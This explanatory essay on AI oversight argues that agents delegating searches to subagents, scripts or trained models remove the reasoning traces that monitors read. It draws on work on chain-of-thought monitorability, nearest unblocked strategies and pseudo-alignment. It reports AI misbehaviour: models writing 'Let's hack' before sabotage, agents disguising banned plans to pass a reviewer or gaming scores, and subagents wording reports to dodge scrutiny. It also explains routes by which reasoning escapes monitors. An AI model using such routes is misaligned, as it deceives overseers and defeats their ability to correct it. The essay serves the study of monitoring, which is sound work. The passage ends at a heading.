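# How delegation removes the reasoning traces overseers monitor

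## Reasoning traces, monitors and blocked strategies

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by reasoning and using tools. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a passage, and many write out their reasoning before they act. The agent's overseers, meaning the people who decide whether its conduct is acceptable or the systems that do so for them, can read this reasoning and stop a plan they would not approve. But an agent can also delegate a search to another agent, to a program, or to a model that it trains for the purpose. Its overseers may then see only the request and the result, not the options the delegate tried in between.

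Two ideas that developed separately explain why this might matter. The first concerns why an agent's reasoning is available as text and how much an overseer can infer from it. The second, which is older, concerns what happens when people forbid a system one way of reaching its goal but leave the goal in place.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Other agents work in much the same way. Software around the language model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine, and the user's request. The model responds with a stream of tokens, or word fragments, that form either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt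 back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of another tool call. One assignment can take hundreds of tool calls, and the main product is often the code the agent changed along the way rather than the closing message.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early and clear definition of a reasoning trace. At step *t*, an agent's context is everything it has observed and done so far, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. A policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) picks the next action from that context. Ordinarily the actions come from a set *A* of actions that the outside world responds to, such as looking up a page. *ReAct* enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, and calls an action from *L* a thought, or a reasoning trace. A thought changes nothing outside the agent and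 brings back no observation. It affects what the agent does next only by joining the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *thought*).

Their everyday example is a cook who thinks, between two steps of a recipe, "I don't have salt, so let me use soy sauce and pepper instead". Anyone who could read this thought would know, before the cook acted, which option the cook had dropped, what replaced it, and why. A reasoning trace, in the useful sense, is a record of the options an agent considered and its reasons for choosing or dropping each.

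A reasoning trace can reveal faults that a reader would miss by checking only the final answer. Yao and colleagues read the reasoning behind 50 correct answers that a model had reached without access to outside sources, and found invented facts or faulty steps in 14% of cases. For another 50 correct answers, where the model could consult Wikipedia between thoughts, the figure was 6%.

The thoughts in that experiment imitated a handful of examples written by people. Today's reasoning models learn to think at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. The text they produce before an answer or action is called the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the reward depends on the final answer, not on how good the chain of thought looks. A model that learns in training to keep an intention out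 of its answers may therefore still reveal it in its chain of thought. The reasoning of an older model that thinks aloud only because a user asks it to is less revealing, since it is under the same pressure to seem helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's writing.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's reasoning, its actions or both, and flags what looks wrong. The job is now too large for human readers alone. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that one frontier agent is typically used to monitor another. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, lists AI companies, outside organisations and governments among those already using AI monitors. When a monitor flags something, the software can block the response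 or replace it with a safer action, or a person can investigate.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that review an agent's actions (its tool calls and outputs), those that review its chain of thought, and those that review both. Activation probes are another kind of monitor, small detectors that work on the numbers inside the model as it runs rather than on text. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with these probes, followed by a model that reviews conduct, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people who respond.

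The difference between monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning is clearest when an action is ambiguous. A programming agent that edits a test file may be repairing a faulty test, or it may be rewriting a sound one so that its own broken code will pass. The edit can look identical in both cases, at least on a quick check, but the chain of thought will often show which it is. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. They add that reading the chain of thought can expose a model that is only pretending to share its developers' goals, even if it has not yet done anything wrong. It can also show researchers that an evaluation is flawed, for instance because the model has recognised that it is being tested.

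AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability therefore depends on the available evidence as well as on the system. The chain of thought is a large part of that evidence. In tests reported in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only actions and outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning.

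Even without delegation, some overseers can read less of the evidence than others. When Codex runs on a customer's computer, the model's reasoning arrives there as a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, Bolin explains, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them also encrypted, that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. The customer can therefore read less than OpenAI could.

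### Why the chain of thought is informative

A model might compute its answer one way and describe a different way in its chain of thought, so an overseer can't assume that the text is informative. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to think it is, which they call necessity and propensity.

Models need to write some of their reasoning down because of how they are built. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Every layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. But a result computed near the top of the stack can return to the bottom, where further computation could build on it, only by being written out as text. The model writes a token, and that token enters at the bottom of the stack on the next step. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps of reasoning, each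 depending on the one before, the model can take without writing anything down. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to a person jotting down the working of a hard sum, and Korbak and colleagues compare it to working memory.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" defines the externalized reasoning property as two claims. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The first claim is a fact about the architecture, but the second describes a habit that models pick up from learning on human language, and a model could in principle come to give ordinary words private meanings.

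Even with both halves in place, the property implies only that some of the reasoning behind a hard task appears in the text. The incriminating part could be short enough for the model to compute between two tokens, without writing it down. The property also doesn't cover harmful acts that take little thought. Korbak and colleagues expect that many of the gravest risks, such as a model copying itself elsewhere or sabotaging research without detection, require long planning, but they leave the question open.

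The cap has also been rising, which leaves fewer tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning. AISI measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working by the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested earlier. In September 2026, reports emerged that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that in general lets a model run the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom Hashim quotes, thought that if this was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable, according to Kahn's *Why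 are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026).

The evidence for propensity comes from observing that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and that they have been bad at stopping. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the same argument, Korbak (2025) mentions that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported the same weakness across leading models, which the company welcomed, as the title indicates. By November, Pachocki (2026) and a team at OpenAI had found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control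 over what it writes. Better basic training also improves a model's ability to reason without writing. The team calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models grow more intelligent.

An overseer needs to know which of the two reasons applies, because they support different conclusions. If a bad plan would have required more reasoning than the model can do without writing it down, its absence from the chain of thought is evidence that there was no such plan, but if the model could have formed the plan silently, its absence shows very little. A model's propensity to write out its reasoning lets a monitor catch some misbehaviour when it appears in the text, but Korbak and colleagues warn against treating the absence of visible misbehaviour as proof of safety. They also concede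 that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

Sceptics have considerable experimental evidence that chains of thought misreport how a model reached its answer. Korbak thinks they overstate the case, because so many of those experiments use questions the model can answer without written reasoning, so the text need not reflect how it got the answer. He cites work from METR and Google DeepMind suggesting that chains of thought become more faithful as tasks get harder. His reply seems right, but it makes the value of monitoring depend on how hard a task is for a given model, and the same task gets easier as models improve.

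Korbak and colleagues list four developments that could make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. Heavier reinforcement learning may cause it to drift away from ordinary English. Developers may train directly on the text to make it shorter or more presentable. Training pressure on the final answers may also change the reasoning that precedes them. New architectures may reason without words. All four change what the model writes. Delegation, which is not on the list, can leave the chain of thought as legible as ever while the search it would have recorded runs somewhere else. The argument from necessity covers only the steps that the model takes itself.

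### The nearest unblocked strategy

The Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a problem that helps explain what an overseer would miss in that case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described the problem before today's agents existed. Suppose a system ranks *X* as its best option, and people add a penalty *P* that they believe excludes everything like *X*. The system's next-best option may then be *X′*, the option most similar to *X* that does not trigger *P*.

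A block is any rule, penalty or filter that people add to exclude a strategy. A substitute is a strategy that the block's wording doesn't cover but that serves the same end in nearly the same way. The article calls this a "nearest unblocked strategy". The cook who had no salt and seasoned the dish with soy sauce, the closest thing to hand, used a harmless substitute.

Yudkowsky's worked example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. Its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, refers to the state of people's brains. In the example, its programmers have already ruled out one strategy, which is to make tiny, very happy brains using few resources. At first all goes well, and the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power. Its understanding of the world improves, so it can conceive of more options.

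1. The AI starts to plan how to give people heroin. The programmers notice before it happens, and add a penalty of 100 units of utility for any event in the category "the AI administers heroin to humans".
2. The AI gets slightly smarter and turns to cocaine. The programmers go through the official schedule of prohibited drugs and add penalties for the rest.
3. The AI begins to think about research into a new happiness drug that is on no list. After some work the programmers define a broader category, the forcible administration by the AI of any psychoactive drug, and the AI stops suggesting research into things just outside it.
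4. The AI wants to build an external system that will administer heroin, since the category covers only what the AI does itself. The programmers extend the penalty to machines in general.
5. The AI now prefers to pay people to administer the heroin. The programmers penalise the involuntary administration of any happiness-producing drug, by humans or AIs, and then have to patch the patch so that the AI does not try to close down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals.
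6. The AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin of their own accord. The programmers add a penalty for AIs that persuade humans to use drugs.
7. The AI goes back to the landladies and their rubbish, and all seems well. It continues to grow more intelligent, until nobody can edit it against its will. It then notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own natural opiates, and look after the twitching bodies. No patch follows.

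Yudkowsky also states the pattern in symbols. In round *i* the AI has preferences *U*ᵢ, and its best available option is *X*ᵢ, which people dislike. They add a penalty *P*ᵢ, which produces new preferences *U*ᵢ₊₁, and the AI settles on something that looks acceptable. When its range of options later expands, the best one under *U*ᵢ₊₁ is *X*ᵢ₊₁, which differs from *X*ᵢ by about as much as it takes to avoid *P*ᵢ. The AI's underlying aim stays the same from round to round, and it bears the programmers no ill will. Each new substitute appears because the AI is now searching a wider range of options.

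The problem arises mainly when a system searches for whatever serves its goal in a domain too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring options. In a comment on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would build an AI around a fixed goal with ad hoc penalties.

In the first six rounds, however, nobody receives an injection. The programmers patch each plan when the AI "starts planning", wants to build something, or begins to think about a line of research. They can do this because Yudkowsky grants them, for the sake of argument, either transparency features that work or an AI that checks its plans with its users. Without either, the programmers would learn about the heroin from the first person to receive it, and about the paid accomplices after the payments had gone out. They could still write penalties, but only after each harm had occurred.

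Seeing the AI's plans also lets the overseers test whether their category is broad enough. In the third round, they know it is because the AI stops suggesting things just outside it. An overseer who saw only the AI's final conduct would notice nothing wrong whether the category was sound or the AI had found a drug that nobody had yet recognised as one.

Besides visible plans, the story requires an AI that cannot yet prevent the edits and does not succeed in deceiving its makers. It ends badly because the editing fails. Yudkowsky allows that a well-designed AI might keep submitting its novel plans for approval indefinitely, but advises against relying on this.

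Rounds four and five already involve a kind of delegation. The block names the AI as the actor, and the substitute strategy uses a different actor, first a machine and then hired people. But the AI delegates only the action. It does all the searching for a strategy itself, so the programmers can read its idea of using a machine or an accomplice. An agent that delegates the search may never have had the idea at all.

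### A video site that may not promote outrage

Suppose a company that runs a video site asks an agent to raise watch time, the total time people spend on its videos. The agent may change the rule that ranks videos for each viewer, but it must not promote outrage. The company enforces this with a filter that rejects any ranking rule that favours videos labelled "outrage" or counts angry reactions.

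The agent could work out a new rule in its written chain of thought. It might consider favouring videos that draw angry reactions, then reject the idea as plainly forbidden. Next it might consider favouring videos with long reply threads. If it then notes that the longest threads are mostly quarrels and proposes the rule anyway, a monitor can see the blocked option, the substitute, and why the substitute would serve the same purpose. The monitor can stop the change before any viewer sees the new ranking. The company is then in the same position as Yudkowsky's programmers.

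The agent could instead write a script that tests ten million rules. Each rule gives different weights to a few dozen signals, such as the length of a video, the speed of the first replies, or the share of viewers who come back within the hour. The script uses past data to estimate how much watch time each rule would have produced, and returns the one with the highest estimate. That rule might favour videos that draw quick replies from people who do not follow the channel. It doesn't mention anger or outrage, and it passes the filter. But if those people mostly reply quickly when a video has infuriated them, the rule may also fill the site with the videos that the company wanted to keep down.

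Or the agent could train a ranking model. Training would adjust millions of numbers inside the model until its rankings were predicted to increase watch time. Even after training, there would be no formula to read, only a model that takes in a viewer and a list of videos and ranks the videos.

Nobody in these stories has to intend harm. The script keeps whichever rule scores best, and if outrage holds people's attention, rules that provoke it will score well whatever signals they use. The filter works on labels, which are crude. Yudkowsky points out that "poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it applies to has an extremely complicated boundary. The set of ranking rules that leave viewers furious probably has a boundary at least as complicated.

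The worry about delegation combines two claims. The first is that delegation makes the search for such substitutes more effective, because an agent that reasons in words may weigh a dozen rules, while a script can test ten million. The second is that delegation makes the search harder to see, because the company's monitor sees only the request for higher watch time and the rule that came back, not the rejected rules or the reason for the choice. Neither claim implies the other, since a script could log all ten million rules it tests, and a second agent could try just three and report only one.

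## What stays readable when a search is handed to an agent, a program or a trained model

A delegated search can leave a full record that the parent (the agent that delegated it) never receives, or it can leave no record at all. So with any handoff, it matters both what the parent gets back and what overseers could find elsewhere.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes outcome-level monitoring, which checks only the final result of a delegated task, from process-level monitoring, which follows the intermediate steps. Under black-box monitoring, the delegator sees only the delegate's inputs, outputs and their direct consequences. White-box monitoring adds the delegate's reasoning, decision logic and memory. The paper is mainly about delegates that are agents or people, but the terms also fit scripts and trained models. White-box access is more useful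 for some delegates than others, because it shows the delegator sentences in a subagent, code in a script and a very long list of numbers in a trained model.

### Subagents

A subagent is a language-model agent that another agent starts. It runs the same loop as its parent, so its exploration produces a reasoning trace, but in most designs the parent never receives that trace.

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, set out the arrangement in the notation of *ReAct*. Their system does "deep research", which means searching the web at length for answers to hard questions. The main agent's history is

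*H* = (*q*, (*τ*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀), …, (*τ*ₙ, *a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*),

where *q* is the user's question, each *τ* is a thought, each *a* an action, each *o* an observation, and *y* the answer. One of the available actions is to call a subagent with a brief, *b*. That starts a separate history,

*H*ˢᵘᵇ = (*b*, (*τ*₀ˢ, *a*₀ˢ, *o*₀ˢ), …, (*τ*ₘˢ, *a*ₘˢ, *o*ₘˢ), *r*),

which ends in a report, *r*. The main agent's next observation is simply *o*ₜ = *r*. Everything between *b* and *r* stays outside its context.

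Lan and colleagues use subagents to save space in the main agent's context, which holds 128,000 tokens and would soon fill with raw search results. They regard most information gathering as "cognitively shallow" even though it uses many tokens, so they have subagents do it in their own contexts. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 without subagents and 57.7 with the full set of delegation tools and instructions. The team then trained a smaller model to delegate in the same way. When it acted as the main agent on the whole of BrowseComp, more than 70% of its tool calls were to subagents. A monitor that read only the main agent's trace would mostly see requests to subagents and their reports.

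The briefs that a main agent writes for its subagents are at least informative. SearchSwarm's instructions require each brief to explain why the subtask matters, what the main agent has established, what remains uncertain, and which directions it has already tried or ruled out. An agent working alone might never write some of this down. Because the subagent starts with only the brief, a monitor can read it to check whether the main agent passed on a prohibition.

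A brief can still omit something that the subagent then supplies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, gives a hypothetical example in which a contractor asks an office chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. Anyone who read the request could have noticed the missing city, but they would have needed the booking agent's trace to learn how it had filled the gap.

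SearchSwarm's subagents must cite a source for every important conclusion in their reports. Lan and colleagues point out that the main agent could not otherwise tell a well-supported finding from an invented one. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 26.4% of the main agent's tool calls opened a web page and only 11.1% ran a search, largely because it was following up the subagents' citations. But citations only help the main agent check the claims included in a report. If a subagent considers five explanations and reports only one, the main agent gets no information about the other four, even if the reported one is well sourced.

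A subagent's account of its own conduct is harder to check than a fact with a link. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) gives the example of two programming agents that report, in the same words, that they resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. One is truthfully describing what it did and why, while the other has chosen the wording most likely to avoid further questions. A parent agent that receives only those words cannot tell the two apart.

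Lan and colleagues could read far more than their main agent could, because they recorded complete runs, including the subagents' thinking, for training data. They then kept only runs that ended in a correct answer and removed samples with faults such as citations to nonexistent sources. This filtering is sensible for training, but anyone who received only the filtered set would be missing the runs that an overseer would most want to see.

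*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for personal assistants in which an orchestrator agent divides a job among persistent "worker" agents, each with its own memory and role.

1. The orchestrator writes the whole plan in a single call, before any worker starts. The plan consists of an overall goal and a list of tasks, and each task names a worker, a prompt and the earlier tasks it depends on.
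2. An ordinary program checks the plan for circular dependencies. Every 300 milliseconds it looks for tasks whose prerequisites have finished, failed or run out of time, and starts them.
3. Each worker receives its prompt together with the overall goal, the results of the prerequisites and the status of the other tasks.
4. When a worker stops, the software forwards its final reply.

The orchestrator gets "only the result, not the intermediate reasoning trace". Zhu and colleagues count this as a benefit because the orchestrator's context does not fill up as the job gets more complicated.

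An overseer could read the plan and object to it before any work began. Zhu and colleagues prefer planning first to letting the orchestrator decide as it goes, because when a job run the second way fails, somebody has to reconstruct the full reasoning to learn whether the fault lay in the plan, a worker or the handoff. But a plan lists tasks, and the options come up only while a worker carries them out. The plan would include the same line, "Find the signals that best predict watch time", whatever signals the worker went on to find.

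Otherwise, an overseer of SemaClaw depends on what the operator has chosen to log. The framework keeps daily conversation logs for each agent and provides hooks that let outside software record or block events such as tool calls. The user sees less. SemaClaw asks for permission before an agent uses external tools, for instance to change a file or contact another service, but not before it sends work to another agent, which SemaClaw treats as internal. So a user might approve a file change without knowing that a second agent devised it.

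A trace can also disappear after an agent has written it. When the agent's history grows too long, its software often replaces the history with a summary, as Bolin described for Codex. Zhu and colleagues explain that such a summary keeps the constraints and decisions but drops the exploration that led to them. If the summary contains an error, nobody can correct it once the original is gone.

All this assumes that the overseers control the delegate. If the delegate belongs to another company, they may see no more than the parent does. Tomašev and colleagues consider a chain in which agent A delegates to B, and B passes part of the work to C. B may not want to reveal who its supplier is, and C's intermediate findings may be trade secrets. They think the workable arrangement is for B to monitor C and send A a signed summary. In their example, the summary lists the subtask as complete, with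 a quality score of 0.87 and five GPU-hours of compute used. A's overseers would learn how good the result was and how much compute it took, but nothing about the options C rejected.

Reid and colleagues separately consider the case where one organisation governs every agent, and still find a problem they call oversight illegibility. The planning and back-and-forth behind a decision are spread over several agents' contexts, so "no single log captures the full reasoning chain in one place", even when each log is readable.

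AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the contents while people told them there were none. Each later agent's inference from the file was fairly reasonable, and only someone who traced the file back through the other agents' logs could see the mistake.

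Sometimes there may be no mistake to trace, because Reid and colleagues allow that harm can emerge from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. At the video site, one subagent might report that quick replies predict watch time, and another that replies from strangers predict it best. The parent combines these findings into a ranking rule. If the rule favours infuriating videos, an overseer could read all three traces without finding any sign that an agent considered anger.

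### Agents that exchange numbers instead of text

The agents described so far write to each other in words. While a language model runs, it also holds many lists of numbers for each token it has read. Some are hidden states that one layer passes to the next, and others are stored in a cache so that the model does not have to repeat earlier computation. Researchers call these internal states latents. A system can copy latents directly from one agent to another, so that the receiver works from the sender's internal state without reading a message.

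Several research systems already pass a model's internal state from one agent to another. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists some that send the hidden state of the sender's last token and others that share the cache built up while the sender read its prompt and reasoned. The attraction is speed and quality. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), compressing the latents made the system up to 24 times faster. In one setting tested in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), passing a cache beat passing text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair.

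In September 2026 the safety organisation Redwood Research warned in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* that such designs could rapidly make communication between agents much harder to monitor. It wants AI companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in latents, store shared memories as latents, or receive parts of one another's caches. Redwood's preferred measure of reasoning inside a model, opaque serial depth, would be an incomplete guide here, because agents can pass on a great deal of information by sharing a cache while adding little depth.

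The latent systems are still research prototypes, and Redwood is writing about what companies are beginning to explore. When agents exchange text, an overseer can often recover what the parent missed by opening the subagent's log. If companies adopted systems in which agents exchange only latents, even full access to the logs would not give overseers a brief or a report in words. The subagent might still write out its reasoning, but a monitor would have to guess what the parent had asked it to do.

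### Programs

When an agent writes a script to do the searching, the script itself is the most informative document. For example, an overseer can read the script that tests ten million ranking rules for the video site before it runs, and see which signals it may use, how it estimates watch time, and how it chooses among the rules. Nobody can know that much in advance about a subagent, because its next idea could be anything.

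Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), engineers at Google, make a similar point in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*. They object that standard tools for automatic tuning can search only within ranges and menus that people have fixed beforehand. A fixed menu is an advantage for an overseer, who can read the options but still may not know everything that combining them can produce. Thirty signals with five possible weights each give about 9 × 10²⁰ rules, and nobody has considered what more than a handful of them would do to viewers.

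The script may leave no record of its search. To find the best rule, it only needs to store the best one so far and its score, and it can discard the rest. In SearchSwarm, for example, the tool agents use to run Python code keeps no variables between calls, so any candidates that a script held in memory but did not print or save would be gone by the next call.

Even if the script saved everything, the overseer would have ten million lines, each with a few dozen weights and a score. The only recorded reason for rejecting a rule would be that another scored higher. Wang and colleagues note that conventional search methods cannot interpret why a configuration succeeds or fails. An agent reasoning in words might reject angry reactions because the company forbids them. In the script's log, a rule built on angry reactions would be one more row of numbers, and nearby rows might hold rules that achieve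 the same thing with other signals.

A script's search is easier to repeat than a subagent's. If the company keeps the code, the data and the starting point of any random choices, it can rerun the search and produce every candidate again, even if nobody logged them the first time. Zhu and colleagues recommend plain scripts for some scheduled jobs partly because a script does exactly what its code specifies. To reproduce a bad decision by an orchestrator, they would need to restore the exact context in which it made the decision. A SearchSwarm subagent is even harder to replay, because it picks its words partly at random and searches a web that keeps changing. But an agent may also write a temporary script, run it on that day's viewing data and delete it, leaving the company with neither a log of the search nor the means to repeat it.

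An agent can also direct a search step by step and leave the scoring to programs. Wang and colleagues built such a system for YouTube, in which agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro propose changes to the model that ranks videos. Each proposal must contain a "delta", which is the change itself, and an "explanation" of what the change is and why it might help. A shared journal keeps every configuration with its scores. Some of the agents work on the reward, the formula that defines what the ranking model should learn to predict. They query data on viewers' behaviour for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, then propose formulas based on what they find. One successful formula added a signal for whether the viewer was actively engaging with the site.

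This is much closer to a reasoning trace than the log of a blind search would be. An overseer could read the journal to see which rewards the agents had considered, and why. But the workflow requires people only to supply the initial research idea and to review the metrics from live experiments at the end. The system runs on the order of a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers, so somebody would have to make a point of reading the explanations. The guardrail in the published prompt limits how far a certain metric may rise, so a reader would have to catch any unwanted effect that no metric measures.

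The explanations also stop short of the ranking model. Wang and colleagues write the training step as

*θ*\*(Φ) = arg min *L*(*D*; *θ*, Φ), over *θ*.

Here Φ is the configuration, including the reward formula; *D* is the training data; *L* is the loss, a measure of the model's error that training is meant to minimize; and *θ* is the weights, the numbers inside the ranking model. The agents write a reason for each change to Φ, but nobody writes one for any value of *θ*.

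### Trained models

Training is a search too, and in principle an overseer can read a good deal of what goes into it: the code, the data, the design of the model and the loss. The search then proceeds by small corrections. At each step the training program works out which direction would reduce the loss, and moves the weights a little that way:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η*∇*L*(*θ*ₜ),

where ∇*L* is the slope of the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. Each version of the weights overwrites the previous one unless somebody saves a copy, known as a checkpoint. The usual record of the exploration is the loss curve, a single number per step that shows how fast the error fell. Saving every checkpoint would preserve all the candidates, and there would still be no reason attached to any of them. What comes back is a file of weights.

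An overseer can read the loss and still not know what the model is trying to do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A training program is an optimizer, and the model it produces may sometimes be one too. If so, there are two objectives. The programmers write the base objective, which the training program uses to choose between models. The model uses the mesa-objective to choose between actions. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training happened to find that performed well on the examples.

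In their illustration, developers train an agent to find its way through mazes and reward it for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red. The base objective is

*O*(base) = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise.

But another objective fits the training mazes equally well:

*O*(alt) = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the trained agent goes to a door if it learned to find doors. If it learned to find red objects, it goes to one of those just as competently. Hubinger and colleagues call the second outcome pseudo-alignment.

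During training, an agent that learned to seek red things could leave an overseer exactly the same readable record as one that learned to seek doors. The code, the mazes and the written objective are the same in both cases, and so is the reward for any given path through a training maze, because the two objectives always coincide there. The agents differ in their weights, and the difference shows in behaviour only once they meet a maze unlike the ones they trained on.

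The argument is conceptual, and Hubinger and colleagues limit it in two ways. First, many trained models may not be optimizers. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, without searching for anything, and an image classifier is generally more like the bottle cap. A ranking model may well be, too. Second, they treat the training program as a simple algorithm rather than an intelligent agent that chooses to create a subagent, although they say some of their points also apply to such an agent.

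The video site would have a problem even if its ranking model had no aim of its own, or had exactly the aim its training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the outer alignment problem, the gap between what people want and the objective they write, from the inner alignment problem, the gap between that written objective and the one a model learns. A company that wants more watch time without outrage, but trains a model on watch time alone, has an outer alignment problem, because a model that faithfully maximised watch time could still promote outrage. The inner alignment problem is a further risk, and reading the training code reveals less about it than about the outer problem.

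People can learn about a trained model by testing how it behaves and by using probes to look for particular patterns in its internal states. Either way, they are studying a finished model without an account of how it came to work.

Agents already delegate to training in this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent produced a training method, written as a program that trained the small model for about 30 minutes and returned its weights.

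The researchers made the agents' side of the work unusually readable. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, motivation, data and loss. The system froze the paper before any results came in, so the agent couldn't adjust its reasons to fit the outcome. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any way that mattered. A shared forum kept the code and score of each attempt. Across all the runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods, each with a written rationale.

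The agents' private reasoning contained things that the papers did not. After the runs, a monitor read the agents' full histories, including their chains of thought, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of them. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In eight cases, the agent had tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a method the researchers reported. The count includes only what the monitor found, but it shows the value of reading an agent's reasoning as well as its final account.

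None of that material describes what the small models learned, so the researchers tested the models' behaviour. They used the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, then a benchmark the agents never saw, and finally simulated conversations with an auditing tool called Petri. The best methods did well on the unseen benchmark for all ten faults. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the small model learned something that raised its score there without improving its results on other tests, and the researchers could only discover this by running those other tests.

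In a further experiment, the researchers made some agents propose more original methods, which scored as well as the ordinary ones, or better, on the benchmarks. In the Petri conversations, however, the original method for sycophancy did worse than the ordinary one, while the original method for power-seeking did much better. Here too, an overseer could not have predicted from the papers, the code and the benchmark scores whether each method would do better or worse.

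Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, using Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. They caution that they measured only ten faults and a few general abilities, so a method could have caused harm that none of their tests covered.

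### The video site with every record kept

Suppose the company that runs the video site keeps every record each kind of delegate can produce and gives its monitor access to all of them.

| | Subagent | Script that tests ten million rules | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the handoff** | A brief asking for a rule that raises watch time. It mentions the ban on outrage only if the parent included it. | Code that lists the signals, the possible weights and the method of estimating watch time. | Training code, viewing data and a loss to reduce. |
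| **During the exploration** | A chain of thought about the rules it considered, in the subagent's own log. | Ten million sets of weights with their scores, if the script saves them or someone runs it again. | A loss curve, and perhaps some checkpoints. |
| **What the parent gets back** | A short report recommending one rule. | One rule, made up of a few dozen weights. | A file of millions of numbers that can rank videos. |
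| **What the monitor could learn about outrage** | Perhaps that the subagent noticed that the busiest threads were quarrels, and recommended the rule anyway. | That the winning rule favours quick replies from strangers. Nothing in the log connects those replies with anger. | Very little until the company tests which videos the model promotes. |

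## Measuring how much reasoning can go unwritten

Overseers would benefit from a measure of how much thinking each kind of delegate can do without leaving a readable record. The closest existing measure is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable step. Researchers designed it for language models, and the published definitions don't cover programs or training runs. It can be extended to both, but the extended measure captures some kinds of search and misses others.

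### The longest unreadable path

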